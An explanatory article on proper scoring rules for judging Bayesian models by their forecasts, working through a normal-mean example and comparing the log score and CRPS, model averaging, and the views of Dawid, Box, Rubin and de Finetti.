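# Scoring rules as a check on Bayesian models: what predictive performance shows about the likelihood and the prior

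## What does a Bayesian model forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

A Bayesian model consists of a likelihood and a prior. The likelihood gives the probability of the data for each value of the model's unknown parameters. The prior is a probability distribution that describes uncertainty about those parameters before the analyst sees the data. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product to give the posterior, the distribution over the parameters after the analyst sees the data.

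Analysts often cannot observe a model's parameters, such as the mean of an endless run of measurements, so they cannot check a posterior directly against the facts. They can, however, check a forecast of the next measurement once it arrives. The likelihood and prior together give a complete probability distribution for data not yet seen, and a scoring rule uses that distribution and the outcome to calculate a number. Meteorologists developed much of this practice to grade weather forecasts, and statisticians now use the same scores to compare Bayesian models. How to use a score to judge the likelihood and the prior separately is less obvious, since neither produces a forecast alone.

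### From prior to forecast

In a simple example, a series of measurements scatters around an unknown mean μ with known variance 1. The likelihood for each measurement is N(μ, 1), where N(a, b) is the normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The prior on μ is N(0, 1). The first four measurements average 0.8.

With a normal prior and a normal likelihood, precisions add, where a precision is one divided by a variance. The prior has a precision of 1 and each of the four measurements adds 1, so the posterior precision is 5 and the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the sample mean, weighted by precision: (1 × 0 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.64. The posterior is therefore N(0.64, 0.2). Its mean is lower than the sample mean of 0.8 because the prior mean is 0.

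To forecast a fifth measurement, the analyst averages the likelihood over the posterior:

p(new y | data) = ∫ p(new y | μ) p(μ | data) dμ

This is the posterior predictive distribution. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a mixture of the forecasts for every possible parameter value, weighted by the posterior. In most applied models the integral has no closed form, so analysts approximate it by drawing thousands of parameter values from the posterior and averaging the corresponding forecasts. This example needs no simulation. The new measurement is μ plus independent noise, so the posterior variance of μ and the noise variance add, and the forecast is N(0.64, 1.2).

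That variance of 1.2 has two parts, which Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026) work out for this kind of model in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*. The noise contributes 1, and would do so even if μ were known. Uncertainty about μ adds the other 0.2. With these variances, the second part equals 1/(1 + n) after n measurements, so it would fall to 0.01 after 99 measurements, while the noise variance would stay at 1. A plug-in forecast leaves out the second part because it treats one estimate of μ as the true value.

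### Adding a rival model

Suppose a colleague thinks there is no effect and fixes the mean at 0. That model has no free parameter, so its forecast is N(0, 1) whatever the four measurements were. The analyst could pick one of the two models and drop the other. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues write in *Bayesian model averaging* that this is standard practice, and that it produces overconfident inferences because the analyst then proceeds as if the chosen model had generated the data.

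Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps both. Each model gets a posterior probability, and *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* sets out the usual recipe for it: multiply the model's prior probability by its marginal likelihood, then rescale so that the results sum to one. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the whole data set. The averaged forecast is then

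p(new y | data) = Σ p(new y | data, model k) × P(model k | data)

In the example, the weights depend only on the sample mean, because the scatter of the four measurements around their average is equally probable under both models and cancels. The mean of four measurements has variance 1/4 if μ is fixed at 0, and 1 + 1/4 if μ varies according to the N(0, 1) prior. So the free-mean model gives the observed mean of 0.8 a density of 0.276, from N(0, 1.25), and the fixed-mean model gives it 0.222, from N(0, 0.25). With equal prior probabilities, the free-mean model has a weight of 0.276/(0.276 + 0.222), or about 0.55, so the four measurements barely separate the two models. A wider or narrower prior on μ would have changed that weight.

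The averaged forecast is a mixture of N(0.64, 1.2) and N(0, 1), with a mean of about 0.35. Dustin, Chaudhuri and Clarke (2023), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, split the variance of such a forecast into the average variance within the models and the variance between their means. The average variance within the models is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × 1, about 1.11. The variance between their means is 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.64², about 0.10, which is roughly 8 per cent of the total of about 1.21. Uncertainty about μ inside the free-mean model accounts for another 9 per cent, and the rest is noise. The between-model share would grow if the means were further apart, and it would be zero if one model had all the weight.

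### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is a function S(F, y) that takes a forecast distribution F and the outcome y and returns a number. Many such functions are bad. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, recognised that a forecaster who knows how he will be scored may focus on the scoring scheme instead of the weather, and announce something other than what he believes. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score immune to this hedging. It is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the others), averaged over occasions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30 per cent chance of rain every time, which matched how often it rained, would have scored 0.42.

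The general condition behind Brier's proposal is propriety. Let G be the true distribution of the outcome and write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes come from G. With scores oriented so that lower is better, a scoring rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when F = G. So no forecast has a better expected score than the truth, and under a strictly proper rule every other forecast does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the idea to John McCarthy in 1956, the same McCarthy who designed the programming language Lisp.

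An improper scoring rule can look sensible. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives the example of the squared error of the forecast mean plus the forecast variance, which seems to penalize both inaccuracy and vagueness. If the true distribution has variance 1, forecasting that distribution gives an expected score of 1 + 1 = 2, while forecasting the correct mean with zero variance gives a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 1. Tuning a model to minimize this score would drive its forecast variance to zero.

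The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, or for continuous outcomes the density, that the forecast gave to the outcome. It is measured in nats. It dates back to I. J. Good's 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. In the published version, *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), Good suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory.

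The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let g be the density of the truth and f the density of the forecast. The expected loss from issuing f instead of g is

S(F, G) − S(G, G) = ∫ g(y) log[g(y)/f(y)] dy

For any positive number x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = f/g and flipping the signs gives log(g/f) ≥ 1 − f/g. We then multiply both sides by g and integrate over the outcomes that can occur under g. The right-hand side becomes 1 minus the probability that the forecast gives to those outcomes, and this difference cannot be negative. So the expected loss is never negative, and it equals zero only if f and g agree (except perhaps on a set of outcomes with probability zero).

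The integral is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Every proper scoring rule has a counterpart to it, the score divergence d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G). Rearranged, this reads

expected score = entropy of the truth + score divergence,

where the entropy is S(G, G), the expected score of the true distribution itself. No forecaster can reduce that part. Suppose the measurements in the example really come from N(0.5, 1). The entropy is then 1.419 nats. The free-mean forecast N(0.64, 1.2) has a divergence of 0.016 and the fixed-mean forecast N(0, 1) a divergence of 0.125, which gives expected scores of 1.435 and 1.544. Almost all of both numbers is entropy. In practice nobody knows G, so nobody can look at a score of 1.435 and tell whether it is nearly perfect or poor. The difference between two forecasts of the same outcomes is informative,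 because the entropy cancels out of it.

### Scoring the fifth measurement

The fifth measurement turns out to be 1. The table gives each forecast's log score and the score it would have had if the measurement had been 0.

| Forecast | Distribution | Log score at y = 1 | Log score at y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free mean | N(0.64, 1.2) | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Fixed mean | N(0, 1) | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| BMA | 0.55 and 0.45 mixture of the two | 1.21 | 1.06 |

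The free-mean model scores best, and the average of the two forecasts comes in between. The average's density at any outcome lies between the densities of its two components, so it can never beat the better one on a single observation, though it can over many. With an outcome of 0, the order would have been reversed. The free-mean model scores better for practically any outcome above 0.46 and worse below it. If the true distribution is N(0.5, 1), the free-mean model therefore wins only about 52 per cent of the time on a single measurement, even though its forecast is much closer to the truth. Propriety concerns expected scores, and one outcome is weak evidence about an expected score, so analysts average scores over many outcomes.

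From here on, lower scores are better, except for quantities customarily defined so that higher is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), probably the most influential treatment, defines scores as rewards to maximise, while most recent work, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, treats them as penalties. Bayesian software often reports the expected log predictive density, or elpd, which *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) defines without the minus sign and sums over all the data points, so higher is better. Older information criteria use the deviance scale, which multiplies a log density by −2. The free-mean model's score of 1.06 would be −1.06 as a reward and 2.13 on the deviance scale.

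### Why the outcomes have to be new

Statisticians call the fifth measurement out of sample because neither model was fitted to it. Scores on the four measurements used for fitting will overstate how well the models predict new data.

In the example, the free-mean forecast is centred at 0.8 times the sample mean. Each of the four measurements contributes a quarter of that mean, so changing one measurement moves the centre by a fifth as much. The expected squared distance from the centre is therefore 0.4 smaller for a measurement used in fitting than for a fresh one. The log score divides squared distance by twice the forecast variance, which is 2.4 here, and this makes each measurement's score about 0.17 nats too high on average. This happens even though the model is correct in this calculation. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian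 models*, make the same point in general: the bias occurs in expectation even if the model family contains the truth and the parameters were drawn from the stated prior. The fixed-mean model's score has no such bias because its forecast doesn't depend on the four measurements. Comparing the models on the fitting data would thus bias the result towards the free-mean model by about 0.17 nats per measurement, which is more than the 0.109 that separated the two expected scores earlier.

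In a simulation by Lindgren, a fitted model scored better than the distribution that had generated the data. The score, for which lower is better, is closely related to the log score (for normal forecasts, it is twice the log score minus a constant). On the 20 simulated points used for fitting, a model of the correct form scored 0.943 and the true distribution scored 1.002. The fitted model scored better on these points because it had been fitted to them. On 2,000 fresh points, it scored 1.510 and the true distribution scored 1.082. The fresh points covered twice the range of the explanatory variable, so part of the fitted model's worse score there is due to extrapolation.

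"New data" can also mean more than one thing. A model of pupils grouped into schools gives one forecast for another pupil at a school already in the data and a different, usually wider, forecast for a pupil at a new school. Gelman and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, since the two forecasts have different uses. But a model may do well at one and badly at the other, so the analyst has to decide which to score.

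An analyst can guarantee that every outcome is new by taking the data in order. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out this approach and called it prequential, short for predictive sequential. The analyst forecasts each observation from the ones before it, scores the forecast, and only then adds the observation to the fit. Because no observation contributes to its own forecast, the approach avoids the over-optimism of ordinary fitting, as Dawid explains in the tutorial *Prequential Analysis*. For the free-mean model, the forecast for the first measurement would come from the prior alone and would be N(0, 2). The forecast variance would then shrink to 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and 1.2 for the next four measurements.

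## How do the log score and the CRPS judge the same forecast?

The log score uses only the forecast's density at the outcome, while the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution and measures how far its probability lies from the outcome. The two scores often rank forecasts the same way. When the fifth measurement in the example turned out to be 1, the free-mean forecast N(0.64, 1.2) had a CRPS of 0.30 and the fixed-mean forecast N(0, 1) had one of 0.60. The free-mean model also did better under the log score. But the scores can disagree sharply about outcomes far out in a forecast's tail and about forecasts that are wrong in different ways.

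### The two formulas

Write f for the forecast's density and F for its cumulative distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability of an outcome no higher than x. The log score is −log f(y), as before, and

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 for thresholds x at or above the outcome and 0 below it. At a single threshold, F(x) is a yes-or-no forecast that the outcome will be no higher than x, and the squared gap is the Brier score of that forecast. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds.

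There is an equivalent form in terms of distances. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term of the distance form is the average distance from the draws to the outcome y, and the second subtracts half the average distance between two draws. The two forms agree because the distance between two points is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate them. A threshold x below y separates a draw from y with probability F(x), and it separates two draws with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting half the second probability from the first leaves F(x)², which is the integrand in the first form. For thresholds above y, the same calculation gives (1 − F(x))². Bayesian forecasts are usually available as simulation draws, and the distance form can be computed directly from those draws and the outcome.

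The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Lindgren proves this by expanding the square and averaging over outcomes from the true distribution G, which gives

expected CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx

The first integral is the score divergence of the CRPS. Only this integral depends on the forecast, and it is zero only if F = G. The second integral is the entropy.

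For a normal forecast N(μ, σ²), with z = (y − μ)/σ, both scores have closed forms:

log score = ½ log(2πσ²) + z²/2

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). The table compares a forecast with standard deviation 1 to one with standard deviation 2.

| Forecast | Score | y = 0 | y = 3 | y = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | Log score | 0.92 | 5.42 | 18.92 |
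| N(0, 4) | Log score | 1.61 | 2.74 | 6.11 |
| N(0, 1) | CRPS | 0.23 | 2.44 | 5.44 |
| N(0, 4) | CRPS | 0.47 | 1.99 | 4.87 |

If the forecast is N(0, 1) and the outcome moves from 3 to 6, the log score rises by 13.5 nats because it grows with the squared distance from the mean. The CRPS rises by only 3.0 because, far from the mean, it is about equal to the distance minus 0.56.

Doubling the standard deviation lowers the log score by 12.8 nats at y = 6 but lowers the CRPS by only 0.56, which is about the most this widening could lower it for any outcome. Spreading a forecast out around the same centre cannot bring its draws closer to the outcome on average, so the whole reduction comes from the second term of the CRPS, which is subtracted and rises from 0.56 to 1.13. The reduction in log score is 3y²/8 − 0.69, which has no upper limit.

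An outcome at least 6 standard deviations from the centre has a probability of about two in a billion under N(0, 1), so an analyst who sees one should suspect the model. Such an outcome is hard to overlook in the log score. Even averaged over 100 forecasts, one outcome 6 standard deviations out contributes 0.19 nats, so a single recording error can decide a comparison between two close models.

### Should only the outcome count?

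Statisticians call the log score local because it depends only on the density the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It is essentially the only proper local score for a continuous variable, a result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to José Bernardo. To see why, suppose the penalty is s(f(y)) for some smooth function s, and the true density is g. The forecaster minimises the expected penalty, ∫ g(y) s(f(y)) dy, while keeping the total probability at 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot help, so g(y) s′(f(y)) must be the same at every y. Propriety requires the minimum to be at f = g, so g s′(g) is constant and s must be a negative multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. Other proper local scores exist only if the penalty may also depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. One of these is the Hyvärinen score, which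 *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) uses for models with improper priors.

Bernardo thought that a score should, in principle, be local, crediting a scientist's conclusions only for the probability they gave to the immediate neighbourhood of the truth. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed, and an example in *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, shows why. There are three ordered categories, and the third occurs. One forecaster had put all the probability on the first category and another had put it all on the second. The log score is infinite for both, although the second forecaster came closer. The CRPS, or its version for ordered categories, gives the second forecaster the better score.

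Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues the opposite using two-humped forecasts. In a simple version, forecast A spreads its probability evenly over the intervals from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. Forecast B has the same shape, moved up by 1, so its lower hump runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The outcome is 0, where A has a density of zero and B a density of 0.5. Yet A has the better (lower) CRPS, at 0.42 against 0.54 for B. This happens because a forecast's CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at its median, and the median of A is 0 even though A puts no probability near it. If the humps stood for a river either staying within its banks or bursting them, few users would call A the better forecast.

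Du also argues that a difference in log score has a direct meaning, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that two forecasts gave to what happened. Du adds that this difference does not change when the variable is transformed. If an analyst switches from rainfall to the logarithm of rainfall, the switch multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels in the comparison. The CRPS depends on distances, which do not transform this way, so its ranking of the forecasts can change.

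However, Waghmare and Ziegel list practical advantages of the CRPS. It has the same unit as the outcome. It equals the absolute error when a forecast names a single value, so an analyst can compare probabilistic and single-value forecasts directly. It also stays moderate when a forecast gives a low density to an outcome close to where most of its probability lies.

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), which argues against a distance-sensitive score for football results, suggests a less subjective way to compare scores, by how many past forecasts each needs to tell a perfect forecaster from an imperfect one. If distance carries useful information, a score that uses it should need fewer. In theory, the log score does best in at least the simplest case, where one of two fully specified forecasts is true. The difference in total log score is then the log-likelihood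 ratio, and picking the forecast with the better total gives the lowest possible error rate, averaged over the two possibilities. This argument does not apply when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are.

### Where each score breaks down

The log score is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero density, and one such case makes the average score infinite, however many other cases it includes. The score is also undefined for a forecast without a density. Rainfall forecasts are the standard example because they give positive probability to exactly zero rain. An analyst can get round this by using the probability when the outcome is zero and the density otherwise, but must then score every competing forecast the same way.

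The log score has a subtler problem when forecasters use densities to predict rounded data. A forecaster who puts 1 per cent of the probability into a spike one billionth of a unit wide around a possible rounded value gives that value a density of ten million. If that value occurs, the log score is −16. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a forecasting contest in Southampton in 2005. Organisers can avoid it by scoring the probabilities of the rounded values or by using the CRPS.

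The CRPS needs no density, but its distance form requires a finite mean. The Cauchy distribution has no mean because its tails are too heavy. This can matter in Bayesian work because, after two normal measurements with unknown mean and variance, the usual vague prior gives a Cauchy posterior predictive distribution. The integral form still gives such a forecast a finite score for each outcome. But if the outcomes follow a Cauchy distribution, the expected CRPS is infinite for every forecast, including the true one, so expected scores cannot distinguish between forecasts.

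### One theorem behind both scores

The same construction produces both the log score and the CRPS. The simplest case is a yes-or-no event with forecast probability p. The construction starts with a convex function, here C(p) = p² − p, and the tangent to its graph at p, extended to 0 and 1. The negative of the tangent's height is (1 − p)² at 1 and p² at 0, which are the Brier penalties when the event happens and when it does not.

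If the event's true probability is q, the expected penalty is minus the tangent's height at q. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so the expected penalty is lowest when the tangent touches the curve at q, which happens when p = q. The gap at q between the curve and the tangent is the score divergence, which equals (p − q)².

Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild regularity conditions, every proper scoring rule has this structure. With penalties instead of their rewards, a score is proper if and only if there is a convex function C of whole distributions such that

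S(F, y) = −C(F) − c(y) + ∫ c(x) dF(x)

where c is the slope of C at F, meaning the rate at which C changes as the forecast moves probability to a given value. The score is strictly proper if and only if C is strictly convex. The "only if" half has a neat reason. For a fixed forecast F, minus the expected score is a linear function of the true distribution G. Propriety says that the highest of all these linear functions at G is the one that belongs to F = G, and the upper envelope of a family of straight lines is always convex.

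For the log score, C(F) = ∫ f(x) log f(x) dx. Its slope at y is log f(y) + 1, and the average of that slope over the forecast is C(F) + 1. The formula becomes

−C(F) − log f(y) − 1 + C(F) + 1 = −log f(y)

For the CRPS, C(F) = ∫ (F(x)² − F(x)) dx, which is the curve p² − p from the yes-or-no case, with p = F(x), integrated over all thresholds x. The construction gives the Brier penalty at each threshold, and integrating these penalties gives the CRPS. In both cases, C is the negative of the entropy.

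The theorem also makes it easy to build scores for several variables at once, such as temperature and wind at ten sites. The log score needs only the joint density. For the CRPS, Gneiting and Raftery replace the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between vectors, which gives the energy score:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

They also allow each distance to be raised to a power between 0 and 2. At a power of 2, the score becomes the squared distance from the outcome to the forecast mean. It is then proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't depend on the forecast's spread.

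The energy score is known to be weak at detecting errors in correlation. Suppose two variables, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8 and a forecaster treats them as independent. The score divergence is 0.51 nats under the log score and 0.025 under the energy score. If the variables are instead independent and the forecaster doubles both variances, the divergences are 0.19 nats and 0.031. The log score therefore penalizes the missing correlation much more than the doubled variances, while the energy score penalizes it less. Waghmare and Ziegel describe an alternative, the variogram score, which is meant to remedy this by comparing the predicted and observed differences between pairs of variables.

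### Six scores and one weather forecast

Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest of North America from January to June 2000. For each forecast, the University of Washington ran a numerical weather model five times, each with starting conditions from a different weather centre. Each of the 16,015 records contains the five predictions and the pressure later measured. The root-mean-square error of the five-run average was 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread of the runs was only 2.13, so the errors were 1.55 times as large as expected from the spread.

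To correct this, Gneiting and Raftery used a normal forecast centred on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation r times that of the runs. They then looked for the value of r that gave the best average score.

| Score | Proper | Best r |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | yes | 2.41 |
| Quadratic score | yes | 2.18 |
| Spherical score | yes | 1.84 |
| CRPS | yes | 1.62 |
| Linear score | no | 0.05 |
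| Probability score | no | 0.02 |

All four proper scores improve when the spread is widened. (The quadratic and spherical scores use the density at the outcome, corrected for how concentrated the forecast is.) The best amount of widening varies by score and is largest under the log score. For normal forecasts, the log score is best when the spread is multiplied by a factor r whose square equals the average of (error/spread)² over all records. In some records the five runs nearly coincided, so the spread was close to zero and the ratio was very large. If one record in a hundred had an error 20 times its spread, those records alone would contribute 4 to the average, which was 5.8 (2.41²).

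The same records have little effect on the CRPS. For an error of 3 millibars and a spread of 0.3, raising r from 1.62 to 2.41 improves the log score by about 10 nats but the CRPS by only 0.13 millibars. The best r under the CRPS therefore stays near the overall ratio of 1.55.

Gneiting and Raftery count this in favour of the CRPS, which they find less sensitive to extreme cases. One could equally say that the log score reflected a real defect, since a forecast with almost no spread and an error of several millibars is a bad forecast. Multiplying every spread by the same factor r is a poor repair in any case, because it cannot widen the near-zero spreads enough without making the others too wide. No single r gave all the forecast intervals the right coverage either. The central 50 per cent intervals contained half of the observations at r = 1.78, but the 90 per cent intervals needed r = 2.11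 to contain 90 per cent of them.

The two improper scores fail for a different reason. The linear score rewards the density at the outcome, without the logarithm, and the probability score rewards the probability within 1 millibar of the outcome. The expected reward is in effect the chance that a random draw from the forecast lands on or near the outcome, and a forecaster maximises that chance by concentrating the whole forecast on the most likely value. With a typical spread of 2.13 millibars, r = 0.02 gives a standard deviation of 0.04 millibars, while the typical error was 3.30 millibars. The linear score is highest at r = 0.05 rather than zero because, with a finite number of records, a spread that is too small misses even the observations closest to the centre.

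Improper scores have been used in practice. Gneiting and Raftery note that Bayesian statisticians have chosen models by the squared error plus the forecast variance, the improper score described earlier, and that meteorologists had used the probability score to assess real ensembles. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulated five forecasters who predicted when something would fail. The one who systematically predicted failure too early got the best linear score. That forecaster's CRPS was 0.576, worse than the 0.495 of a forecaster who used the same information correctly, and the log score also ranked the two in the right order.

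### Choosing between proper scores

Propriety ensures that a score ranks the true distribution first, but it doesn't determine the order of the other forecasts. The divergences of two proper scores are both zero at the truth, but they can differ on which of two wrong forecasts is closer to it.

Suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1) and we must choose between two forecasts, N(0, 2), which has double the true variance, and N(0, 0.5), which has half. Their divergences from the truth under the log score are 0.097 and 0.153 nats, so the wide forecast is better. Under the CRPS they are 0.020 and 0.014, so the narrow one is better. More data would only make each ranking more certain.

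Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that if one forecast is too wide by some factor and another is too narrow by the same factor, the narrow one always has the lower expected CRPS, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is because the CRPS divergence is in the units of the outcome and stays the same if forecast and truth are swapped. For example, suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and the wide forecast is N(0, 2). Dividing every value by √2 also divides the divergence by √2, and gives a truth of N(0, 0.5) and a forecast of N(0, 1). Swapping these two gives the narrow forecast N(0, 0.5) for the original truth, so the wide forecast's divergence is exactly √2 times the narrow one's. Under the log score, which forecast does better depends on the distribution family. The wide forecast scores better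 for normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, among others, but worse for the inverse gamma.

Buchweitz and colleagues found this effect in rankings of the leading forecasters in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths in the pandemic. The same forecaster won under both scores, but the one ranked sixth under the log score came second under the CRPS, and the one ranked fourth fell to eighth. Forecasters with unusually wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS.

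Waghmare and Ziegel think this is unavoidable and advise choosing a score that suits the application. Dawid and Musio show how to construct a score from any decision problem. The forecaster takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true, and the score is the resulting loss. Such a score is always proper. For example, if gritting a road costs 1 and an accident on ice costs 5, the council should grit whenever the probability of an accident without gritting exceeds 0.2, and the score is what the council pays. This score is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same action and therefore get the same score.

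The standard scores for yes-or-no events are weighted sums of such losses over all possible probability thresholds for action. The Brier score weights these thresholds equally, and so does the CRPS, which applies the Brier score at each cutoff of the outcome. The log score weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), so a decision with a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5. This makes the log score a natural choice where rare events matter. It also suits Bayesian statistics because it is the score that matches the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem. Du recommends always reporting it, with or without other scores.

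The choice of score matters more when the models are worse. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) fitted forecasting models by minimising different scores, then compared them on new data. Fitting a model with the score later used to evaluate it helped more when the model was more misspecified, provided the model was flexible enough for the choice of score to make a difference.

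The most recent large comparison is *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a machine-learning study that tested models on 101 data sets. Each model predicted one column of a table from the others, and the ranking of the models changed with the scoring rule. They also cite an earlier study by Merkle and Steyvers in which the rankings by Brier score and by log score had a correlation of only 0.15. Landsgesell et al. conclude that no score is best for every purpose and that evaluators should announce theirs in advance. A forecaster who doesn't know the score cannot tell whether to take more care over the centre of the distribution or its tails.

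## Why can a model averaged over its uncertainties be judged by its forecasts?

A scoring rule needs only a forecast distribution and an outcome, so it can score a weather service, a person or a statistical model in the same way. We can't observe a Bayesian model's parameters or which of several candidate models is correct, but averaging over these unknowns removes them from the forecast. In the example, the BMA forecast for the fifth measurement doesn't depend on the unknown mean μ or on which model is correct, so we need only the measurement to score it.

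Two models can give the same forecast for one measurement but different joint forecasts for several. Suppose a rival model fixes μ at 0.64 and sets the noise variance to 1.2. Its forecast for the fifth measurement is N(0.64, 1.2), the same as that of the free-mean model, in which 0.2 of the variance comes from uncertainty about μ. No score on that one measurement can distinguish the two models. But a Bayesian model also gives a joint forecast for any number of future measurements. Under the free-mean model, the next two measurements have a correlation of 1/6 because they share the same unknown μ, while under the rival they are independent. If the free-mean model is right, its joint log score for the next 20 measurements will be better by 1.02 nats on average.

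### Who wants Bayesian models checked, and why

Dawid's prequential approach relies most heavily on forecasts. The analyst forecasts each observation before adding it to the fit. Dawid held that evaluators should judge a forecaster only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the method behind the forecasts or what the forecaster would have announced if the data had been different. On this view a prior needs no special defence, since it can help or harm only through the forecasts.

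This view also helps interpret BMA weights. Formally, a model's posterior probability is the probability that it is true, assuming that one of the models on the list is true. That assumption is hard to believe in most applied work. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, prefers to read this probability as the probability that the model is the most useful one on the list, and points to Dawid's analysis as a way to give "useful" a precise predictive meaning.

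George Box argued in 1980 that Bayesian statisticians need one tool for estimating parameters and another for criticising the model. The posterior works well for estimation but poorly for criticism. Suppose the four measurements had averaged 5 instead of 0.8. The free-mean model would have produced the posterior N(4, 0.2), which has the same variance as before and gives no sign of a problem. For criticism, Box used the distribution that the model gives to the data before anyone sees them. Here that distribution is N(0, 1.25) for the average of the four measurements, so an average of 5 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. The probability of a result at least that extreme is about 8 in a million, so the analyst should doubt the prior, the likelihood or the data.

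Donald Rubin argued in 1984 that Bayesians should use frequencies to check their models. If parameters came from the prior and data from the likelihood, the model's 90 per cent forecast intervals would contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. A Bayesian can accept this calculation because it uses only the Bayesian's own model. Anyone can then count how often real outcomes fall inside the intervals. Rubin thought Bayesian statements were scientific because observations could contradict them in this way. Krüger and colleagues say it is now widely accepted, following Rubin, that evaluators should judge Bayesian forecasts by frequentist principles and use no prior information in doing so.

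Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi went further in 2013. They saw a posterior as a deduction from testable assumptions, including the prior, and thought that scientists learn most when a test shows the assumptions to be wrong and they build a better model. Their argument supports checking forecasts, but it gives little support to BMA because they were sceptical of giving posterior probabilities to whole models.

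Box, Rubin, and Gelman and Shalizi mainly wanted to find out whether a model conflicts with the data rather than score it. Tools such as posterior predictive checks are designed for this, which Krüger and colleagues call absolute assessment. They use scoring rules for comparative assessment, which means choosing between two or more forecasts.

### Do coherent beliefs need an outside grade?

A strict subjectivist can object to this. For Bruno de Finetti, a probability was one person's degree of belief, and there was no true distribution for it to match. The person's beliefs only had to be coherent, meaning that nobody could use them to construct a set of bets that the person was certain to lose. A coherent forecaster whose forecasts turn out poorly will revise them by Bayes' theorem, which already takes those outcomes into account, so it is unclear what an external score would add.

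The objection is partly right, because the definition of propriety given earlier refers to a true distribution G, and a subjectivist may deny that G exists. But the score can be calculated without G, and the definition works just as well if G is the forecaster's own belief. A scoring rule is then proper if the forecaster expects no other forecast to score better than announcing that belief.

De Finetti used a score to define coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.6. The Brier score is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if it doesn't. Lowering both probabilities by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them add up to one and gives scores of 0.405 and 0.605. These are lower, and therefore better, whether or not it rains. De Finetti called a set of forecasts coherent if no alternative beats it in every possible outcome.

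Coherence is a weak requirement, however. Someone in a desert who forecasts a 99 per cent chance of rain every day is coherent, but has a Brier score of 1.96 on each dry day, when the worst possible is 2. The dry days need not change the forecast. If the forecaster is certain that the chance of rain is 99 per cent every day, independently of the past, updating by Bayes' theorem will leave the forecast at 99 per cent.

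A subjectivist's own beliefs also imply how well their forecasts should match the outcomes. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. For example, they must be certain that it will eventually have rained on 70 per cent of the days that had a 70 per cent forecast. The same reasoning applies to finite records. If it rains on only 50 of the first 100 such days, the forecaster's own probabilities imply that a result this low had a chance of about 1 in 45,000. The forecaster can put this down to bad luck, but cannot object that the standard comes from outside their own beliefs.

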